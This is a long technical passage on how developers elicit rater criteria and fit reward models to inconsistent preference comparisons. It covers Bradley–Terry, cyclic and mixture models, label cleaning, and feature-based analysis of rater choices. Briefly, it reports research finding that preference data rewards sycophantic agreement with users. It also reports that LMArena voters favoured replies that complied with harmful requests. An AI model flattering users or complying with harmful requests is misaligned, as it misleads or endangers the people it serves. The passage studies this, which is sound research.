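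None of the three subjects involved tone or timing, so the results may not carry over to conversational quality. A developer could adapt the method by having the model write new replies for the user to judge. For the bad-day message, the model might offer a reply that asks a question and gives one tip, to find out whether the user dislikes all advice or only long lists. The model can also ask directly about length, the feature that Chen and colleagues found most strongly associated with ratings.

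### Grading examples while writing criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) present EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write criteria and automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or down. EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches these grades, and reports how well the selected checks match them as a set.

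The report uses two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check catches, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that the checks wrongly reject. EvalGen combines them as

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 - false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 - false failure rate)

Shankar and colleagues first tested the tool on outputs they had graded themselves, giving it 16 of the grades for each task. On product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and wrongly rejected 39% of good ones. An older system that chose criteria without human help used nine checks and caught 49% of bad outputs, while wrongly rejecting the same share of good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both systems caught only 33% of bad outputs.

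The researchers then watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The standard task was to check whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people and things from tweets. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with ratings ranging from 1 to 6.

In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs,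 they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns.

Criteria drift can mean that people are learning what they want, or that they are lowering their standards to fit what the model produces. The change from "all" to "most" could be either. To investigate, a developer can have people grade replies from several models and from human writers, then regrade the earliest ones under the final criteria. If people using the final criteria excuse one model's habitual faults but not similar faults in other replies, they have probably lowered their standards.

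Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, which they compare to law that courts keep refining as new cases arrive. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish this. But their finding does give developers a good reason to let raters grade some replies before finalising a rubric, and to record which version of the criteria each grade was based on.

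### Interviews about cases and comparisons of three

Interviewers can also start from a real event. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying how experienced fire commanders make decisions. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who described some signs of infection that the medical literature of the time did not list.

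The interviewer asks the person to choose a difficult case they handled and tell the story, and listens without interrupting. Together they build a timeline and mark the points where the person made a decision or came to see the situation differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks what the person would have done if the facts had been different.

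For an AI conversation, the transcript can replace much of the timeline, so the interview relies less on memory. A rater might say that the conversation about the failed presentation went wrong when the assistant suggested practising in front of a mirror. When asked what they had noticed just before that, the rater might say that the user had not finished the story. The interviewer could then ask, "What if the user had to present again tomorrow morning?" If the rater would now want the tips, the developer has learned that urgency matters, a criterion the rater might never have listed.

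The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, uses comparisons to help people find words for the differences they notice. The interviewer shows three examples and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The person names the similarity and its opposite, then rates every example on a scale between the two. The interviewer repeats this with other groups of three until the person has nothing new to add.

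Suppose a rater sees three replies to the bad-day message. Reply A is "Oh no, in front of everyone. What happened?", reply B is the list of tips, and reply C is "That sounds awful, but it happens to everyone. You'll do better next time." The rater first says that A and C respond to the person, while B responds to the problem. When asked for another difference, the rater says that B and C close the subject, while A leaves it open.

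| Scale from 1 to 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the problem (1) or the person (5) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Closes the subject (1) or leaves it open (5) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| How much the rater likes the reply | 5 | 2 | 2 |

How much the rater likes a reply follows the second scale more closely than the first. Three replies are far too few to show that openness is the cause, but a dozen varied ones would show whether the pattern continues. The developer could then write pairs of replies that differ mainly in openness and see which the rater picks. The grid's advantage is that the rater supplies the terms, whereas a form with a scale for "empathy" might have missed the difference between A and C. But the grid can still capture only qualities the rater can name, and the rater may think of different qualities when comparing different groups of three.

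### Whether questioning creates the preference

The main objection to these methods is that the questions may create the preferences they are supposed to uncover. Li and colleagues checked for this by having one group judge test cases after an interview and another judge the same cases after writing a paragraph about their preferences. They found no difference between the groups in the proportion who said yes to each case. But both groups had put their preferences into words, so the comparison can't show how either would have answered without being asked about them first. Individual changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

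One argument for questioning is that a considered preference is a better target than a first reaction. The person who accepted the ".edu" address had improved on their original rule, so it would be odd to hold them to the original. This argument is convincing when a question brings up a case or fact that the person had overlooked, but less so when the person only becomes attached to what they have already said. One EvalGen participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

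Developers can test which of these has happened by showing new replies, a few weeks after the interviews, to the same people and to people they never interviewed, and asking only for choices. If the criteria from the interviews predict the later choices well, and the two groups choose in similar ways, the interviews probably brought out preferences that people already had. If the criteria worked only on the day of the interview, the interviews probably created temporary preferences. If the interviewed group shows a lasting change, the developer has to decide whether it is an improvement, for example by asking whether people remain satisfied with the replies they chose.

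The answer may depend on the quality in question. Users experience warmth and pace as they read, without an interviewer, so developers should usually set both according to users' unprompted reactions. Flattery is different because a user may enjoy it every time and still, on reflection, not want an assistant that flatters them. The developer then has good reason to follow the considered preference, even though it will predict the user's next quick choice less well.

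## Fitting a model to comparisons that contradict one another

Some answers will conflict however carefully a developer asks. Raters may prefer reply A to B and B to C, but C to A. A reward model that gives each reply a single score can't reproduce this cycle, called an intransitivity, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. How to handle the cycle depends on whether it comes from raters' mistakes, from the way one person chooses, or from combining the answers of people who want different things.

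### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score, which is the same for every rater and occasion, and predicts choices only from the differences between scores. This means the odds multiply: if raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Choices can therefore violate the model without forming a cycle, for example if raters prefer A to C only 70% of the time.

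Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters chose reply i over reply j a total of wij times, the developer maximises

sum over all i and j of wij × log(1/(1 + exp(-(ri - rj))))

The fit improves when we raise the score of a reply that has won more often than the current scores predict, or lower the score of one that has won less often. In the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins therefore equals its actual number.

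Suppose raters compare three replies to the bad-day message. Reply A asks "What happened?", reply B lists tips, and reply C says that it happens to everyone. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each reply therefore wins 60 comparisons against one of the other replies and 40 against the other, or 100 out of 200. Equal scores predict 100 wins for each, so the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts that each will win half of its comparisons with either of the others. Raters with no preference would produce the same scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that it doesn't matter which reply the assistant gives.

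The choices alone can reveal the difference if there are enough of them. A likelihood-ratio test compares this fit with one that gives each pair its own probability. Here the test statistic is 12.1, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times if the Bradley–Terry model were correct. With only 10 comparisons per pair, split 6 to 4, the statistic is 1.2, which would be matched or exceeded more than a quarter of the time.

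Scores can fit comparisons poorly even when the preferences are not circular. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, separate the comparisons into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C with a strength of 1, but A to C with a strength of only 0.5. The closest scores put A and B, and B and C, 0.5 apart. This leaves a cyclic part of 0.5 in each comparison, but raters still prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. Singh and Davidov explain that a cycle appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the linear part.

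Many preference datasets contain only one labelled pair per prompt, so a developer can't look for cycles among the replies to a single message. The contradictions appear across similar conversations instead. For example, when three users each describe a bad day, labellers may prefer questions to tips for the first, tips to reassurance for the second, and reassurance to questions for the third. A reward model scoring all three styles will tend to score them about equally, so some other property, such as length, may decide which reply scores higher.

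### Cycles that come from combining raters

Now suppose that three equal groups of raters judge the same replies, and that every rater is perfectly consistent.

| What the group wants | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To talk about it | A (question) | B (tips) | C (reassurance) |
| To fix it | B (tips) | C (reassurance) | A (question) |
| To feel better | C (reassurance) | A (question) | B (tips) |

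Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this a Condorcet cycle. Whichever reply the assistant gives, two thirds of raters would have preferred the same alternative. The Bradley–Terry model again gives all three replies equal scores, although every rater has a clear favourite.

If all raters are consistent, the three majorities in a cycle can't all be larger than two thirds, because no rater's ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences. A cycle of 80% majorities would therefore show that some raters were contradicting themselves.

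*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't be true for only three replies, because raters who rank three replies at random produce a cycle about 9% of the time, even with many raters. Cycles become hard to avoid when there are many replies, but real raters agree about the worst ones, so cycles are rarer than they would be if the rankings were random.

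Combining raters can also change the winner when there is no cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with showing that the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies like a Borda count, a voting method that rewards a high average position. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the question to the tips and the tips to the reassurance, while 40% prefer the tips to the reassurance and the reassurance to the question. The question beats each rival in 60% of comparisons, for an average of 60%. The tips beat the question in 40% and the reassurance in 100%, for an average of 70%. The model therefore gives the tips the highest score, even though most raters rank the question first.

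This isn't obviously a mistake, since the tips are nobody's last choice and the question is the last choice of 40%. But the result depends on the developer having included the reassurance, which nobody ranks first. Without it, the question would have won by 60 to 40. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values, and that averaging treats disagreement as noise when it may carry information.

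### Whether one person's preferences go in circles

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule that can lead one person's preferences into a cycle. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores are within 3 points, the employer picks the more experienced one. If there are three candidates, and each scores 2 points higher but has less experience than the one before, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by 4 points. A rater who cares most about warmth, and uses brevity to decide between replies that seem about equally warm, could form the same kind of cycle when comparing replies that gradually get warmer and longer.

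Tversky tested this with five bets, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that small differences would be easy to ignore. After a first session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed likely to show cycles, and each of them compared every pair of bets 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the two bets were next to each other in the series, but only 15% of the time when they were the two extremes. Tversky later explained transitivity to the students, who were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

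Tversky's standard was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that such violations don't show that anyone has circular preferences. It gives the example of an academic who is offered two of three places, A, B and C, to meet a student and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes with the day, and she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Her three rankings are like those of the three groups of raters, but one person has them on different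 days. A rater who pictures a different user each time could produce the same pattern.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a changing mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. For any three options, this requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) - P(x over z) ≤ 1

The academic's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 - 1/3 = 1, the most the rule allows. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, but x over z only 70% of the time, would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the rule, because 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.7 = 1.1.

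By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students showed a statistically significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, and found four significant violations, about as many as a 5% false alarm rate would produce. They then ran a new experiment with 18 students, whom they did not select for signs of cycles. Each student compared every pair of bets within three sets, 20 times per pair. Two of the 54 resulting datasets showed significant violations, both from the same student.

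These results show that consistent but changing preferences could explain most of the data, but they don't establish that this is the explanation. The 60% cycle in the first example gives 0.8, so it passes easily. Someone with a genuinely circular preference would also pass if they chose against it at least a third of the time. The approach of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. Birnbaum (2011) questions this approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* and contrasts it with another way of analysing such data.

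Other researchers have found stronger evidence that individuals' preferences can form cycles. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and concluded that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering whether random but transitive choice could explain them.

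Three bets, each with three equally likely payouts, show how the paradox works. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second pays $1, $6 or $8, and the third pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. But the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations, and so does the second against the third, and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the bet more likely to pay more will therefore have circular preferences without making a mistake.

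Cycles in one person's preferences therefore seem possible but uncommon, except among options that researchers designed to produce them. A developer could create such options by accident, for instance by having a model rewrite one reply at five slightly different levels of warmth and length. Evidence from bets also can't establish how often people who rate AI conversations have cyclic preferences.

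### How many cycles to expect from slips

Suppose a rater has a consistent ranking of three replies and makes a mistake on each comparison with probability e, independently each time. The chance that the three choices form a cycle is

e(1 - e)² + e²(1 - e) = e(1 - e)

If a rater is equally likely to make a mistake on any pair of replies, mistakes alone should produce cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) at half the rate at which the rater would contradict an earlier choice in a retest. A rater who repeats 80% of choices should therefore produce cycles in about 10% of triples, and someone who clicks at random should do so in 25%. Mistakes are usually rarer when replies differ more, which should make cycles rarer too. If the developer finds many more cycles than the retest predicts, mistakes are probably not the whole explanation.

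Recent measurements come from LLM judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If these rates cover all triples, random mistakes on about 5%, 14% and 19% of comparisons could produce them. The rates don't show how often people's preferences form cycles, and newer judges may produce fewer cycles.

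In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models' own preferences, more capable models had fewer cycles on one set of questions (a correlation of -0.67). The correlation weakened to -0.60 when the models that most strongly favoured one position on the page were left out. On another set of tasks, with similarly biased models left out, it was only -0.25 and not statistically significant. Models with a strong position bias were also more likely to have cycles. For example, a judge that always picks the first reply will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", whatever the replies contain. A developer should therefore show each pair in both orders before treating a judge's cycle as a preference.

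### Finding the source before choosing a remedy

The developer can find the source of a cycle by having each rater judge all three pairs, then judge some of them again. If individual raters are mostly consistent but their combined choices form a cycle, more labels will only measure the cycle more precisely. The developer should record which rater made each choice, look for groups with different tastes, and consider having the assistant ask what the user wants.

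If the same person repeatedly prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, separating the raters won't help. The developer should ask what changed between comparisons. If the rater pictured a user with another presentation tomorrow in one comparison and a user who wanted to complain in another, the rater needs a fuller description of the situation. A rater who ignores small differences in warmth could score each reply's warmth separately or see all three replies together. If the cycle disappears when the rater judges the pairs again, it was probably a slip, and taking the majority of repeated answers will usually correct it.

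### Models that allow for different raters

The smallest change to the Bradley–Terry model is to give each rater a reliability, bk:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-bk(rA - rB)))

A rater who clicks at random gets a reliability near zero, so their choices do less to shrink the score differences estimated from other raters. Reliability adds only one number per rater, but all reliable raters still share one ranking, so it can't explain the three groups. Someone with unusual tastes could even get a low reliability. Giving each rater their own weights on features such as length would solve that problem but requires much more data. Chen and colleagues could barely estimate such weights from a typical PRISM participant's six conversations.

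A mixture model is a compromise, in which raters belong to a small number of types and each type has its own scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over types of (share of raters × that type's probability of preferring A to B)

The developer can fit the model by alternating between estimating each rater's type and updating each type's scores. With three types, the model can represent one group that wants to talk, one that wants to fix the problem and one that wants to feel better. The developer then learns that the replies suit different people, whereas equal scores suggest that the replies are interchangeable.

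Separate pairs may not contain enough information to find the types. Suppose half of raters rank the replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But in the first case B is everyone's second choice and a safe compromise, while in the second A is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that pairs alone cannot identify the distribution of tastes, and that the developer needs rankings of at least three replies.

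Linking several choices by the same rater also helps. People who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the former population, but prefer C to B in the latter. Without these links, the developer has to make further assumptions about each type. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a mixture model to recover two orderings from repeated choices by language models that looked incoherent when combined. This result is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show that human raters fall into a few neat types.

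Siththaranjan and colleagues take another approach, in which the reward model estimates a distribution of scores for each reply. If the scores follow bell curves with averages mA and mB and standard deviations sA and sB, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mA - mB)/√(sA² + sB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose a bland reply and a divisive one both average 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Against an excellent reply with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the bland reply would win only 0.2% of the time and the divisive one 17%. The developer can use this difference to find replies that some people love and others dislike, even if the model doesn't identify who those people are. The cost is that the developer has to estimate the spread as well as the average, usually from choices that don't state why people disagreed. Bell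 curves also can't represent a cycle, because the reply with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Distributions with other shapes can, as the three bets show.

### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model predicts the outcome of each pair without requiring all the predictions to fit one ranking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe a version that represents each reply as a list of numbers, v, and computes

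P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-s)), where s = vAᵀ W vB

With the matrix W, swapping A and B reverses the sign of s. With two numbers per reply, one can picture the replies as points around a circle, where each reply beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced replies then form a cycle, and the right scale reproduces the 60% result exactly. The developer has to compute only one list per reply. A network that reads two replies together can also represent cycles, but it would need 2,016 comparisons to judge every pair among 64 replies.

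The circle makes it harder to represent a reply that is better than all the others. No fourth point can beat three evenly spaced ones. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions makes it possible to represent such a reply in some cases, but no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every possible cycle. Their hybrid model therefore adds the Bradley–Terry score difference to the cyclic term, so that an excellent reply can have a high score while the other replies still form a cycle.

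On data with artificial cycles, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the general model. The improvement was smaller on RewardBench 2, a test in which reward models pick the best of several replies:

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General, best version | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid, best version | 57.63 | 70.95 |

These results don't show that cycles in real preferences limited the Bradley–Terry model's performance. With Llama, the general model did no better than Bradley–Terry, and the hybrid gained less than a point. Small design choices had effects of about the same size. Removing one constraint on the cyclic term lowered the score of one version of the hybrid by 0.97 points and raised the score of another by 0.58.

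When preferences form a cycle, there is no highest-scoring reply to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two assistants, each trying to write the reply that people prefer. The developer looks for an equilibrium, an assistant that no rival would beat more than half the time:

maximise over assistants π the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

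For the three replies in a cycle, the solution gives each one a third of the time. A rival that always gives the tips would lose to the question 60% of the time, beat the reassurance 60% of the time and tie with itself, for an average win rate of 50%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this idea as a maximal lottery. If one reply beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, and adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the outcome. In the earlier 60–40 example, the lottery would choose the question, while the Bradley–Terry model would choose the tips.

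The equilibrium protects against a rival that most people prefer, but each of the three groups would receive its favourite, middle and least favourite reply equally often. If the developer can find out which group a user belongs to, giving that user their favourite is clearly better than picking at random. Training is also more complicated, because the assistant has to compete against changing opponents. An assistant that varies its approach to bad news at random may also seem erratic.

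Bradley–Terry is enough when raters mostly agree, or when their disagreements wouldn't change which reply the developer picks. It also suits scarce data because it has fewer parameters to fit. To check whether it is enough, the developer can train it and a more flexible model on the same choices and compare their predictions on new ones, including complete triples from the same raters. If the flexible model predicts no better, its extra parameters are probably fitting noise. For conversation, a mixture is usually worth trying before a cyclic model, because differences between types of rater can help the developer decide what the assistant should ask its users.

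### Removing conflicts from the data

Developers can instead keep the Bradley–Terry model and remove or correct the labels that contradict it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. They began with fewer than a million pairs. People checked some of the labels, and LLM judges labelled other pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. They trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times.

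To clean the remaining millions of pairs, they trained another reward model only on labels that people had checked. They kept a pair if this model and either the main reward model or the LLM judges agreed with the original label. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight rounds of filtering and correcting produced a reward model with an average benchmark score of 83.0, compared with 72.2 for the original data. Their best final model scored 88.6 across seven benchmarks, although it used only the Bradley–Terry objective.

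To check the labelling, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-checked pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and similar checked examples | 93% | 84% |

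In another check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When Liu and colleagues used two older reward models as the filter instead, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones. This is good evidence that their method corrects many labels most people would consider wrong, particularly where facts or code can show which response is better.

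The 92% agreement is weaker evidence about taste. The people who checked the labels followed guidelines and lists of desirable qualities that LLMs had drafted for each pair, rather than simply saying which reply they liked. High agreement on subjective pairs may mean that the labels follow the guidelines, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may miss minority preferences. They also don't report agreement separately for objective and subjective reversals. About three quarters of the pairs were objective, so if the reversed pairs had the same mix, agreement could be 98% on objective pairs and only 74% on subjective ones and still be 92% overall.

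The team also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where people couldn't choose between the two responses. Some of the discarded pairs were two requests for clarification that differed only in phrasing. Discarding them makes sense for a general reward model, but a developer who wants the assistant to ask better questions when a user has had a bad day may need those pairs.

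Leaving conflicting labels mixed together also causes problems. In early experiments they describe as under-studied, Liu and colleagues found that combining opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious features such as text format. Their appendix presents the cleaning as a way to handle cycles, but they report agreement rates and don't count cycles before and after the cleaning.

Before deleting a conflicting label, a developer can check whether it was an error by showing the rater the same pair again, along with any relevant facts. A rater who misread a reply or missed a false statement will probably change their answer, while one who dislikes being asked questions after a bad day will probably repeat it. The developer can also test whether a rater's other choices predict the labels that a filter rejects. Random errors should be unpredictable, so if the same raters keep preferring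 tips to questions, the filter is removing their preferences.

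## Inferring unstated criteria from choices

A reward model that predicts raters' choices well gives each reply a score but no reason for it. A developer can find the reasons without asking the raters by using a form of policy capturing, as researchers did with doctors. A doctor's cues are already on the patient's chart, but the developer first has to work out what the cues in a conversation might be, and hundreds of properties of a reply could matter.

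The developer starts by proposing features, such as "asks a question" or "uses a list", and measures each one in both replies of every pair. A regression then estimates how differences in these features affect the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b1d1 + b2d2 + ...)))

Here d1 is how much more of the first feature reply A has than reply B, and b1 is that feature's weight. The developer then tests the weights on choices not used in the fit. If 100 features are unrelated to the choices, about five will still look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Finally, the developer shows the criteria to people and asks whether they endorse them. Methods differ mainly in where the features come from.

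### Features listed by a language model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between AI replies. They used Claude 2 to generate features of replies, then merged those with similar meanings. This left about two dozen, including "friendly", "concise", "truthful" and "agrees with the user's stated beliefs". They then used GPT-4 to judge which reply in each pair had more of each feature, or whether the two were equal.

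The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect. When a reply led on one feature and tied on the others, its probability of being chosen rose from 50% to at most about 56%. Agreeing with the user's views was among the strongest features, although truthfulness also helped. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the data somewhat rewards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

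Their list had separate features for agreeing with views the user states and views the user implies. The regression could not reliably separate their effects, because a higher weight on one and a lower weight on the other fitted the choices almost as well. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported the combined effect. They also hid each feature in turn and refitted the model, to see how much an unmeasured feature could change the results. Agreement still had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. This check is more reassuring about missing features that resemble those on the list than about features of a kind that nobody proposed.

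GPT-4's labels could also distort the weights. If it would rate a reply highly overall, it may label that reply more engaging and more relevant, just as the students who liked a teacher came to like his accent. The weight on "engaging" would then partly measure how often GPT-4's overall ratings agree with the raters'.

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

A list of features written in advance will probably miss any that nobody expected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find features in the replies themselves. They first use an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract one reply's list from the other's. The resulting numbers contain information about how the replies differ, but people can't interpret them.

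A sparse autoencoder converts this difference into a few features. It is a small neural network with an encoder that turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values and a decoder that rebuilds the 1,536 numbers from those values. Training makes the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. Only about four features per pair can be nonzero on average, so the network rebuilds the numbers most accurately when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. For the bad-day replies, one feature might have a value of 2 because the first reply asks a question, and another a value of -3 because the second reply uses a list.

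The features start without names, so Movva and colleagues show a language model five pairs of replies in which a feature has a large value and ask what distinguishes the replies. They generate five candidate names this way, and a second model uses each name to label 300 other pairs. They keep the name whose labels correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test.

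A name can pass this test and still fit its feature poorly. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average across all features was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and advise people to read pairs with a range of feature values. A developer who sees "expresses warmth" should check whether the feature also responds to exclamation marks.

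They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On five of them, the features achieved an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, with a range of 30% to 93%. The table gives some of the effects, with the difference in length held constant. LMArena is a website where users vote between two models' replies. Raters for Community Alignment chose among four replies that one model had written to reflect diverse values.

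| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | -14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | -31 |
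| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 |

The first row averages over every kind of request in the dataset, so it doesn't show that raters would dislike "What happened?" as a reply to someone who had a bad day. A question is more annoying when someone has asked how to boil an egg. The features also capture nothing about the prompt except what the reply reveals. In a separate test with embeddings, adding information about how prompt and reply fit together improved predictions on HH-RLHF, though it made little difference on average across datasets. To learn what raters prefer in replies to bad news, a developer should rerun the regression on conversations about bad news.

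A correctly named feature can still suggest the wrong preference. Raters tended to reject responses that discussed sustainability, but hostility to the environment probably doesn't explain this, since three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that users had mostly asked about something else. Raters probably rejected the responses because they were irrelevant, but a reward model trained on those choices might penalize discussion of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

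On LMArena, the refusal feature picked out pairs in which one reply correctly declined a harmful request and the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly preferred the other reply. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited dataset. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. The users had meant their choices, so reversing the labels overruled a preference rather than correcting an error. Because the researchers knew which feature was responsible, they could do this without discarding the rest of the data.

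The features are useful even before anyone compares the replies, because they show how the replies differ, and raters can only reward differences that the replies contain. If every candidate reply to someone describing a bad day offers tips, comparisons can't show whether people would rather be asked what happened. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content.

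Researchers can also put the autoencoder inside a reward model, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does. This shows what affects the reward model's scores, which may differ from what affected the raters' choices.

### Principles written by a language model

Another method uses a language model instead of embeddings to guess the raters' reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for a short list of principles, or constitution, from which a language model can reconstruct the original choices. They show the model one comparison at a time and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and have the model apply each remaining principle to all the comparisons. A principle gains a point for each choice it predicts correctly and loses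 one for each it predicts incorrectly. The few principles with the highest scores become the constitution.

A constitution's benefit is hard to detect when the model already shares the raters' tastes, so Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a sample of human comparisons. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution written from 65 reversed comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices in a separate test set. On the original choices, a constitution did not really improve agreement.

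They then used the method to look for biases. In PRISM, the model applied the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" to 97% of the comparisons, and the principle matched people's choices in 57.7% of those. It is unlikely that nearly every pair contained a padded reply, so the model was probably picking the longer one. The result therefore suggests that people somewhat preferred longer replies, not that they liked padding. The words "overly" and "lacks" came from the model that wrote the principle.

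Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. The risk is greatest with little data. They wrote one constitution from 30 comparisons by people from one region, who seemed to like a particular model for its conciseness. With so few comparisons, they could not test the constitution on new ones.

Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Weights were statistically significant for 43 of the 50 autoencoder features and 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly, and did not include the preference for unsafe replies found in the LMArena data. But some principles stayed significant when the regression included both sets, so a developer may learn from running both methods.

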